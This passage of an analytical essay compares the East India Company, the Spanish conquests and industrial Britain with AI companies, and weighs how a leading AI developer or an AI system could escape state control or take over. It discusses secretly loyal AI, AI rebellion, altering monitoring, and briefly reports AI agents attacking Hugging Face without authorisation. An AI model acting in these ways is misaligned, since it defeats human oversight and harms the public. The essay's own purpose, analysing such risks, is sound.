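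Like the English company, the Dutch East India Company struggled with the cost of governing territory, but it had no province as rich as Bengal. For most of the eighteenth century, running its territories cost more than it earned from trade. A war with Britain in the 1780s took ships and cargoes it could not afford to lose. The Dutch state took over its management in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799. After the Napoleonic Wars, its lands became a colony under the Dutch government.

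The British state took away its trading company's powers over several decades while the company was still operating, whereas the Dutch state took over a company that was already bankrupt. In both countries, the company had become a government that could not cover its costs, and there was a state able to take over its territory.

### Why the states won

Phillips and Sharman think companies became weaker as states became more capable. Wars became more expensive, which hurt companies that had to make a profit. European states became much better at governing from a distance. They hired salaried officials through competitive exams and suppressed the pirates who had made private navies necessary. By the mid-nineteenth century, a government could run an empire itself. An Independent Institute review of their later book *Outsourcing Empire* adds that new international law left less room for the special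 bargains that companies had struck with local rulers.

This explains why the British state no longer needed the Company, but only partly why a company with more soldiers than the British Army gave in. Part of the reason is that its soldiers were in India, while its directors, most of its shareholders and the courts that enforced its monopoly were in Britain. The senior officers of the Company's army were British subjects, and its ships had to cross seas that the Royal Navy controlled. From the mid-eighteenth century, the Crown also stationed its own regiments in India.

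In the early nineteenth century, Parliament heard the complaint that the East India Company was so rich it would endanger the state if its wealth were not so far away. That distance gave the company's officials in Calcutta freedom to act, but it also kept their army out of British politics. When Parliament moved to take over India in 1858, the directors resisted with a petition written by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of their senior officials.

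## Are AI companies like the East India Company?

At its height, the East India Company had a larger army than Britain, but Parliament still took its territory away. Three recent writers have compared the Company with today's technology firms. All three think private firms are gaining powers that used to belong to governments, but they disagree about how that happens and how well a government could resist.

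### Three versions of the comparison

Allison Stanger, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote about an "AI Raj", a reference to British rule in India, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2025. In the extracts in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, she argues that commercial success helped the East India Company justify one new power after another, and that technology firms are now doing in months what once took generations. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran for President Trump in 2025. It began with access to federal payment systems, and within weeks its staff could reportedly alter government databases. Stanger expects private firms to take over public functions in the flow of information, critical infrastructure and money.

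She also writes that few people at the time noticed the Company becoming a ruler. This is hard to reconcile with the powers the Crown openly gave it and with what Clive told Parliament in 1769. Musk's authority also came from a president who could take it back, and in both cases the government could have refused to grant the power.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, writes specifically about AI companies in a Bloomberg column, which appears in ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). It begins with a G7 summit where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat with heads of government. Mukunda argues that power, unlike wealth, can't grow for everyone at once, so elected leaders lose whatever influence the executives gain. He also thinks that investors' valuations make sense only if one company ends up with a monopoly, and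 that this company might be the most powerful in history. The claim about valuations is doubtful, since several companies have made fortunes from cloud computing at the same time, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Britain nationalised the East India Company only after the company had ruled much of India for a century, and Mukunda wants governments to limit the AI industry's power sooner.

Dalrymple's essay, published in the New York Times in August 2026 and reprinted by DT Next, says the big technology companies are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was at its peak. Investors value Nvidia at more than $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output, and SpaceX launches about three-quarters of everything that goes into orbit. The comparison with Germany makes Nvidia look bigger than it is, because a company's value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while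 a country's output covers a single year. Dalrymple is still the most hopeful of the three about what governments can do. According to Common Dreams, he concludes that "states can master corporations", even those with armies, and that governments still have the legal tools but lack the courage to use them.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, says that today's technology companies may lack the East India Company's economic and military power but arguably have more cultural and political influence around the world.

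Stanger and Dalrymple write about large technology companies in general, and most of their examples would matter even if AI stopped improving. An intelligence explosion would change the comparison, because the company leading it might overtake everyone, including its own government, within months, while the East India Company overtook its neighbours one province at a time.

### Seven features compared

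The last column of this table assumes that one company leads an intelligence explosion and that its AI systems obey it.

| Feature | East India Company | Leading AI companies, December 2026 | Match | If one company led an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of authority by the state | A charter with a trade monopoly and, later, the right to make war | Government contracts, but no legal monopoly or governing powers | Not matching | It might not need a grant |
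| Own army | 154,500 soldiers in 1805 | None, though they supply armed forces | Not matching | It might develop weapons or control other people's |
| Own tax base | The taxes of Bengal, and later of most of India | None; they depend on customers and investors | Not matching | Customers might have no alternative |
| Influence over legislators | Many members of Parliament owned its shares | Lobbying and election spending, often on opposite sides | Partly matching | No rival could match its spending |
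| The state's financial dependence | The government relied on its payments and its trade | Little direct dependence, but heavy private investment | Partly matching | Growth and defence might depend on it |
| Distance from supervision | About ten months for a question and answer | Close by, but outsiders cannot see much internal work | Partly matching | Its systems might change faster than anyone could inspect them |
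| Whose territory is at stake | India, far from the voters and courts of Britain | Mostly the home country, with many users and workers abroad | Partly matching | Its own country would be at risk too |

### Lobbying and elections

The Company had influence inside Parliament. Dalrymple writes that more than a fifth of its directors sat there at some point. AI companies mostly have to influence legislators from outside, and they spent record amounts on this in 2026.

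OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that from July to September, OpenAI spent $1.53 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and Nvidia $2.15 million. These three figures add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog's total, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. These sums are not unusual in Washington. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

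AI companies' efforts to influence the US government have had mixed results. The companies failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, and Anthropic's lobbying did not prevent the export controls on its models in June. But Trump signed an executive order curbing state regulation. Dalrymple presents the order as a return on the $35 million that technology companies and executives gave towards Trump's inauguration and the $290 million that Musk spent on the 2024 elections. Trump may have wanted the order anyway, since he argues that tighter rules would help China.

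Much more money went into elections, through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Public First Action raised $80 million, half from Anthropic. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super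 PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge found $21.3 million in spending by the two networks in official filings, while Mukunda puts spending by "AI billionaires" on the race at more than $29 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

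The November elections went worse for the industry. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign. Among November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the other Republicans whom the two networks backed in the closest races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

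Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers took this as a sign that the companies knew how unpopular AI had become.

Mukunda thinks the AI industry can gain power even when it loses elections, because every politician now knows it will spend millions against its opponents. Any fear this creates would show in how the new Congress votes, so the election results can't settle the question. But members of Congress can at least find AI money on both sides of the argument. If one company had a monopoly on the best AI, its side might be the only one with that much money.

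### Military ties

No AI company has its own soldiers, but several now work closely with the US armed forces. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and OpenAI works with the defence company Anduril to counter enemy drones, according to ThePrint. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's systems when they captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. xAI has a deal for the military to use its Grok model on classified systems, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

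In June 2025 the US Army commissioned OpenAI's chief product officer and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Dalrymple, quoted by Common Dreams, thinks the commissions put them ahead of their 18th-century counterparts in one way, because they hold positions of federal power. But the commissions also put them under the army's chain of command, whereas the East India Company's officers took orders from the Company.

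So far these contracts have given the companies little power over the government. The commentary in Dispatches predicted that the Trump administration would almost certainly have to accept defeat because Claude was so deeply embedded in government systems. But by November, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude for war activities. Anthropic did not depend on the Pentagon's money either, since the full $200 million would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its late-2026 rate.

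Satellites are a closer parallel to a private army. DT Next's reprint of Dalrymple describes how Musk's Starlink connected drones, artillery and frontline units after Russian strikes destroyed Ukrainian communications networks in 2022. SpaceX operates the network, so it can decide where the service works, even during a battle. Anthropic had no such power over the copies of Claude it delivered to the Pentagon.

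In an intelligence explosion, stored copies of a military AI model would soon be out of date. Military AI might therefore become more like Starlink, with the developer providing its model as a continuous service that it could threaten to withdraw.

### Taxes and bailouts

Once the Company could tax Bengal, it could pay soldiers without pleasing customers. AI companies have a similar growth loop, in which revenue pays for chips, the chips help produce better models, and the models bring in more revenue. But they have to keep selling, and customers can leave or investors can stop putting in money. This makes AI companies easier to control than the Company was, at least while they have competitors. If every business needed one company's AI to survive, that company could set its price almost like a tax.

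The British government had a lot to lose if the East India Company failed. DT Next reports that by the end of the 18th century, the Company was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to about a quarter of all government spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue in late 2026 was roughly $69 billion, or about 1% of US federal spending.

A collapse in AI investment would do more damage than these figures suggest, because chipmakers, cloud companies and their lenders have all bet on growing demand. Jagannathan predicts in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance* (2026) that OpenAI would be rescued or merged with a stronger company, because too much money depends on it.

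The Company's rescue shows how a government can end up making policy for a company. *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes Dalrymple explaining that Parliament wanted to help the Company earn back the money it had received in 1773. Parliament therefore let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, undercutting the merchants there. Protesters in Boston threw tea into the harbour, and within three years the colonies had declared independence.

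But the bailout also came with conditions, and a US rescue of an AI company could too.

### Power at home and abroad

In the 18th century the East India Company had as few as 35 people at its London headquarters, while its army was in India. Parliament could summon the directors, but it could not quickly stop a war in Mysore. The leading American AI companies have their managers and many of their data centres inside the United States, where a court order or the police could reach them the same day. This makes them easier to control than the Company was, as long as they still need those people and buildings.

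The same closeness could later make an AI company more dangerous. Distance kept the East India Company's army out of British politics, whereas the government in Cotra's scenario would depend on a company in its own country for its defence.

People in other countries already have less say over these companies than Americans do. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI used Kenyan workers, hired through a contractor for less than $2 an hour, to label abusive content for ChatGPT. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* applies Stanger's argument to India, where many services run on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. India has more ways to respond than Bengal did, because it has built its own digital identity and payment systems and can bargain with access to its huge market.

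American control over an AI company would not necessarily protect Indians. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes US tech companies and the federal government as a coalition that is often in conflict but powerful enough to weaken other countries' control over their own digital systems. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. To people abroad, a US takeover of the leading AI project might look much like the Crown's takeover of India in 1858, which changed the ruler without giving Indians a vote.

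### Soldiers who could mutiny

The Company had to bargain with the people who fought for it. In 1766 its British officers in Bengal threatened to resign together because Clive had cut their allowances. The sepoys' mutiny in 1857 led to the end of Company rule. After the Crown took over, thousands of the Company's European soldiers protested that they had been transferred without their consent, and the government had to let them go home.

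AI systems might resist orders much less than human employees would. Claude refuses some requests today largely because Anthropic trained it to, and Anthropic could train it differently. A chief executive could give an AI workforce orders that employees would have refused or leaked to the press, without fearing a staff revolt like OpenAI's in 2023. This is one of the clearest ways an AI company could be more dangerous than the East India Company.

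Obedient AI could also help a government that took control in time. A government that seized a model's weights and had enough chips could keep every copy working, whereas soldiers can quit when they dislike a new employer. The government would lose that advantage if the model were secretly loyal to its old managers.

AI can disobey as well, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. An AI rebellion might spread further than the sepoys' did. In 1857 most of the Bengal army mutinied, but the Madras and Bombay armies largely stayed loyal, so the British still had Indian troops to fight for them. A company running thousands of copies of one model would have no equivalent of these separate armies, because if training had given one copy a tendency to rebel, the others would probably have it too.

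### Supervision from headquarters

The East India Company's directors waited months for news from Calcutta, but an AI company's managers can watch their systems at work, as Anthropic does with its automated monitor. If monitoring works, an AI company should have less trouble controlling its systems than the East India Company had controlling employees who started wars to enrich themselves.

But close supervision helps whoever is in charge, including someone with bad intentions. The Company's directors could not have planned a secret campaign in India without relying on hundreds of officials who had their own interests. An AI company's chief executive might need only its AI systems and a few people who could change the monitoring.

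Outside supervisors would have more material than they did in 1773, when ministers gained the right to see the Company's political letters. An AI company can keep a record of every instruction and action. Government inspectors would need access to these records, and probably their own AI to find what mattered in them.

They would also have to work quickly. Stanger points out in the extracts from The Jackpot that congressional hearings take months or years, while a company can change its software overnight. She cites Taiwan as evidence that democracies can move faster. Its government uses the online platform Pol.is to let thousands of citizens help shape policy. This might speed up agreement on a new law, but it would not reveal what a company was running inside its data centres.

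### From 85 years to a few months

The Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Parliament passed its first law to control the Company's government of India in 1773 and a stronger one in 1784, but the Crown did not take over until 1858. If a software explosion took one year instead of those 93, Congress would have to pass its first law after about a month and a stronger one in the eleventh week to keep the same relative pace.

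A modern government could act faster than Parliament, which was slow partly by choice. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not need a new law. But Anthropic complied, and the government already knew that the models existed. If a company had made rapid progress in secret, the government might not know about its models, and the company might not comply.

Parliament also had regular opportunities to change the terms, because it renewed the Company's charter for only 20 years at a time, in 1793, 1813 and 1833. AI companies have no comparable charter that expires. They therefore lack the legal protection the Company enjoyed, but they also have no fixed date by which they must bargain with Congress.

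Parliament also had time to correct its mistakes. The 1773 act worked badly, but Pitt's government improved on it 11 years later. In a fast takeoff, an AI company might no longer have to obey the law by the time legislators could fix a similar mistake.

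## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show about small forces with an advantage?

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with roughly 500 men in April 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521, whereas the East India Company needed most of a century to conquer India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also argued that a six-month lead in AI could be decisive, thinks conquests like Cortés's show that a small group with a modest advantage can take over a much larger society. If he is right, the leading AI project might not need most of the world's wealth, or irresistible weapons, to take over.

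### The claim Kokotajlo was answering

Kokotajlo had often heard that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. On this view, an AI system, which would start in one laboratory with little money and no army, would have to grow far faster than the rest of the world or invent something like swarms of tiny self-copying robots. One version of the argument was that China is much more capable than any one person and still cannot conquer the world, so an AI system would have to be more capable than China.

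In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) drew on the examples of three early sixteenth-century conquerors. He wrote mainly about an AI system that escapes human control, but the argument would apply equally to people who direct an obedient one. He took most of his facts from Wikipedia and warned readers that he was not a historian.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
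|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final siege | Tens of thousands of troops | Usually many more than his own force |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final siege | Inca factions and peoples the Incas had conquered | Local forces in many battles |
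| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic before he arrived | No important part |
| Outcome | Fall of the Aztec capital | Spanish rule over the Inca empire | Control of several major ports |

Cortés marched to Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The Spanish governor of Cuba had not authorised a conquest and sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, defeated that force and recruited its survivors. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and returned in 1521 with a huge allied army and 13 boats for the lake around the city.

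Francisco Pizarro reached Peru just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother for the Inca throne. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through the captive emperor for months, then killed him. He went on to take the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. The Spaniards put Manco Inca on the throne as a puppet, but he escaped and rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

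Afonso de Albuquerque worked for the king of Portugal, who wanted to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, so merchants could still send spices to Europe through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he says the plan was complete by that year.

### Technology and experience

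Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these victories but not sufficient. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He thinks the Europeans also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this before. The Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades building forts along the African coast.

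Kokotajlo later tested his argument in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* by writing down what he expected to find in a long narrative history, then marking his own answers. He found that Pizarro had consulted Cortés before the invasion, while the Incas knew nothing about events in Mexico. They let Pizarro past their forts, came unarmed to meet him and kept obeying Atahualpa after his capture. If they had known what happened to Moctezuma, they might have avoided all three mistakes.

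He also ranked the Spaniards' technologies by how much they helped Cortés. Horses came first, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, although he thought the boats might have been essential to the siege.

People disagree about how large this advantage was. Cartwright's *Conquistador* (2022) calls Spanish weapons "all but invincible" against warriors whose weapons were centuries behind. If that is correct, we can learn little from these conquests about what a modest advantage can do. Kokotajlo, replying to a similar point after his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, said that many of the Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spaniards had come close to destruction several times.

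The Incas also adapted by capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, according to *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books on the conquests. Spanish equipment probably gave a large advantage in open battle, but not one large enough to defeat an empire without help.

In the talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. An invader can start by defeating one rival, gain allies from the victory and use them against the next. He thinks an AI takeover could work similarly, without miraculous technology. In his original essay, he imagines a group of people with AI advisers defeating a group without them. By the end, the advisers might be the real rulers, relying on the people who obeyed them to suppress everyone else.

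### How much did disease matter?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that the conquests succeeded mostly because of disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases new to the Americas. Smallpox is thought to have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, it killed Moctezuma's successor and many commanders before the final siege. Barnett concluded that the lesson for AI might be the danger of engineered pandemics, rather than the power of a small technological lead.

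Kokotajlo first replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, who still won against much larger forces. He also pointed out that smallpox reached central Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had captured Moctezuma. It killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard. From his later reading, Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%.

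Kokotajlo also replied that a small force's victory would be almost as remarkable even if disease had killed most of its opponents. Suppose 500 invaders face a society of five million, which outnumbers them 10,000 to one. If disease kills 90% of the population, the remaining 500,000 people still outnumber the invaders 1,000 to one. He also thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to 50%.

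This calculation assumes that a society's power falls in proportion to its population. Barnett thought a society that lost 90% of its people would hardly function at all. Commanders would die, survivors would have to care for the sick, and nobody would harvest the crops. The remaining soldiers could still fight, but only if they had food and knew whose orders to follow.

The timing supports Kokotajlo on the early part of Cortés's campaign, but Cortés's success then depended on a hostage and ended in a revolt that nearly destroyed the Spanish force. In Peru the evidence favours Barnett, because disease probably helped cause the division that gave Pizarro his opportunity. Kokotajlo correctly answered that civil wars often happen without epidemics, but this narrows his conclusion to saying that a small force can sometimes conquer a society already in turmoil.

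Kokotajlo accepted this limit for a time. He added the words "in times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his essay, then withdrew them after reading three history books. One was by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s. Dyck describes recent historians as trying to escape Prescott's picture of a few brave and technologically advanced Europeans. Another, *1493*, gave disease a larger part in the fall of Tenochtitlan than Kokotajlo did, which he thought was an exaggeration. He tested his analogy more seriously than most people do, but the test was not strong enough to justify removing the caveat.

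Albuquerque is also a weaker counterexample than he looks. Kokotajlo is right that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people than the attackers had. But Albuquerque won a chain of ports and did not try to conquer the large empires inland, whereas the Iberian forces that took over two empires had the help of disease. Better warships let the Portuguese choose where to fight and keep their coastal forts supplied.

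According to StrategyPage's review of *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that Europeans built notable land empires between about 1500 and 1800 only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. The East India Company's conquest of Bengal is an important exception, but it came about 250 years after Albuquerque's campaigns.

### Who did the fighting?

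Most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs were Indigenous. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the story that a small number of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between Indigenous peoples.

The archaeologist David Carballo thinks the Spanish invasion of Mexico would have been impossible without Indigenous allies (*Native conquistadors*, Oxford University Press, 2021). The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he first reached their territory in September 1519, then joined him. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, knowledge of the country and a refuge after the retreat from Tenochtitlan.

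Spanish accounts gave these allies too little credit. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* explains that Spaniards deliberately understated Indigenous forces in the service records they sent to the crown. In the Tlaxcalans' own record, they rescued Cortés during the siege. Alva Ixtlilxochitl, in *The Native Conquistador*, makes his great-great-grandfather, a prince of Tetzcoco, the hero of the same war. The Tlaxcalans and Alva Ixtlilxochitl wanted recognition too, so their accounts need as much caution as the Spanish ones. But Spanish and Indigenous records both show that Cortés did not defeat the Aztecs with a thousand men alone.

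By Kokotajlo's figures, the defenders of Tenochtitlan outnumbered the Spaniards by between 80 and 300 to one. But with their allies included, the attacking army had between 81,000 and 201,000 people. The defenders may have outnumbered this army by as much as about 3.7 to one or been outnumbered by as much as 2.5 to one, so the two sides may have been roughly equal in size.

Cortés therefore did need an army comparable to his enemy's, but he did not have to bring it with him. This is strong evidence against the idea that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined, but much weaker evidence that a few people with better technology can defeat everyone else. Kokotajlo's own account relies heavily on allies, who he estimated made up 98% of Cortés's army.

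The Spaniards made up about 1% of the coalition but ended up ruling the rest. Carballo thinks this happened because their allies misunderstood what they were helping to build. A victorious city in central Mexico usually demanded tribute and left local rulers in place, whereas Spain was beginning to govern its empire directly. So the Tlaxcalans had good reason to expect a new dominant partner rather than a colonial government. They kept some self-rule for the rest of the century but had to keep petitioning the Spanish king to protect it.

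Disease probably mattered more at this stage than in the siege. Cartwright gives Mexico's population as 25 million in 1520 and 3 million in 1556, a fall of 88%, though historians dispute the first figure. Settlers kept arriving from Spain while the peoples who might have expelled them were dying. Kokotajlo also suggested that disease might have helped the Spaniards turn on their allies, but he was unsure.

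An AI company could similarly gain power through partners who expected to remain independent. A government might use the company's AI to defeat a rival, and other businesses might use it to beat their competitors. Each partner could be making a sensible choice and still help the company become too powerful for any of them to remove. The partners would have more warning than the Tlaxcalans did, because people have been discussing this danger for years. But if the company's systems improved very quickly, its partners might know as little about what those systems could do as the Incas knew about Spanish cavalry.

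### Attempts that failed

Kokotajlo chose three famous successes, which could make conquest by a small force look easier than it was. He denied that this explained the pattern, because three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades were unlikely to be a coincidence. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar cases and quickly found Albuquerque. He also said there had been few failures, since the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones.

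When asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve groups had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru, but he died in 1542 after searching for riches for three years in what is now the southeastern United States. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led a disastrous expedition across the snowy Andes in 1534. By the time he got through, another Spaniard had claimed the area around Quito.

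These men had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés and more experience of the Americas than he had in 1519. But most of them did not find a rich, centralised state whose subjects wanted to overthrow it. Technology and experience therefore explain less of the conquerors' success than Kokotajlo suggests, and the kind of society they attacked explains more.

The Maya, by contrast, had no single emperor to capture. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions argued that the Maya held out better because they were already divided into many states. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. A world with several AI developers and many governments might be harder to take over for the same reason, unless they all depended on one company's model.

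Larger European forces also failed in places where disease did not help them. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* reports that Portugal and the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain, spent huge amounts of money and manpower in North Africa and gained little. Further south, Europeans had forts on the African coast from the fifteenth century but did not conquer most of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

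Barnett saw this delay as strong evidence for his view. Malaria and other diseases killed Europeans in tropical Africa, and the later conquests came after doctors had begun using quinine against malaria. Kokotajlo replied that if disease kept Europeans out, Africa does not show that their technology and cunning were inadequate. This is a fair defence, but it also means disease may have decided the result on both continents. In that case, a modest advantage was enough only when no larger factor was working against the invaders.

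### Who ended up in control?

The conquerors of Mexico and Peru did not keep control for long. The Spanish crown licensed an expedition's leader to conquer whatever he found in return for a share of the profits, while adventurers bore the cost and danger. Cartwright explains that once there was a territory to govern, the crown pushed the conquerors aside and sent professional administrators. The Council of the Indies supervised the empire from Spain.

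Cortés became governor of New Spain, but other Spaniards sued him over how he divided the loot, and a viceroy was governing the colony by 1535. Pizarro quarrelled over the spoils with his partner, Diego de Almagro, whose supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. The crown also faced pressure to restrain the conquerors. Restall writes in *Apocalypse Then?* that the court took the friar Bartolomé de las Casas seriously when he condemned their atrocities. The New Laws of 1542 limited what settlers could demand from Indigenous people, and many conquerors rebelled.

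The most dangerous revolt was in Peru, where Pizarro's brother Gonzalo defeated and killed the viceroy in 1546. The king sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, who arrived without an army but had the power to pardon rebels and suspend the laws they hated most. In 1548 much of Gonzalo's army deserted to la Gasca, who had Gonzalo executed. Like Cortés and Pizarro, the crown won largely by recruiting its enemy's soldiers.

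The king could do this because the conquerors still depended on Spain for legal titles to land and labour, noble rank, European goods and a market for their silver. From the beginning, they had also claimed to act for a powerful king, which helped Cortés and Pizarro get audiences with emperors. Gonzalo could defeat a royal official, but he could not easily persuade his followers to give up what the king could offer.

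A small group that took power with AI might therefore lose it to its own government, even if the government had contributed little to its success. But the Spanish crown had years to respond, and it could appeal to human soldiers by offering them pardons and property. A government could make similar offers to an AI company's staff and suppliers, but those offers would not sway AI systems loyal to the chief executive.

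## What does industrial Britain show about a state that pulls ahead?

Industrial Britain pulled ahead of its rivals over generations, mostly by producing more, whereas the conquistadors seized empires within a few years. Britain is therefore the closest precedent for Tom Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He uses it to suggest that the United States could pass half of world output, the threshold his argument requires.

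### An eightfold rise

Davidson writes for Forethought that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the US about 70%. Eight times the present US share of 25% would be an impossible 200%, so he multiplies US output relative to everyone else's. If the US makes 25 units and other countries make 75, an eightfold relative rise gives 200 against 75, or about 73% of the total. The same calculation takes China from 20% to two thirds, which Davidson finds more plausible if very advanced AI requires a huge industrial build-up.

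But a footnote to Forethought's essay shows that the eightfold rise took four centuries, from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Historians usually date the industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1840. Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which are rough for the early years, allow a comparison over shorter periods:

| Period | Britain's share of world output | Relative rise | US share after the same rise from 25% |
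|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 (Davidson's figures) | 1% to 8% | 8 times | 73% |
| 1700–1870 (Maddison) | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.1 times | 51% |
| 1820–1870 (Maddison) | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.7 times | 37% |

On the second row the US would barely pass the halfway mark, and on the third it would fall well short.

Much of the long rise also came from population growth. Britain's population grew about tenfold between 1500 and 1900, while the world's grew about three and a half times. That difference alone would have nearly tripled Britain's share. AI workers might have the same effect as a growing population, which is roughly how Davidson expects growth to accelerate. But then the forecast depends on his growth model, and Britain's history adds little support.

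Britain never came close to producing half of world output. The US has not come close either, even though it led the world in computing for decades. Davidson acknowledges that the US has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past 100 years.

Britain's growth also depended on foreign markets. *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an estimate that British income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, but would have risen by only 5% without those markets. It concludes that Western Europe as a whole pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and that Britain gained little on its neighbours. This fits Davidson's view that a trading bloc is more likely than a single country to outgrow everyone else.

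### Keeping machines and mechanics at home

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its technology. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. The laws covered trades including textiles, metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining. From 1749 it was a crime to entice workers in any British or Irish manufacture to emigrate. Under an Irish law of 1785, anyone who recruited textile workers to go abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

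Manufacturers took their own precautions. Many closed their doors to strangers, and some built mills like castles, with high walls and a gatehouse. One Norfolk mill owner let foreigners in, expecting that a complicated machine would discourage them from copying it. Workers also had a reason to keep secrets, because teaching foreigners would eventually lower their own wages.

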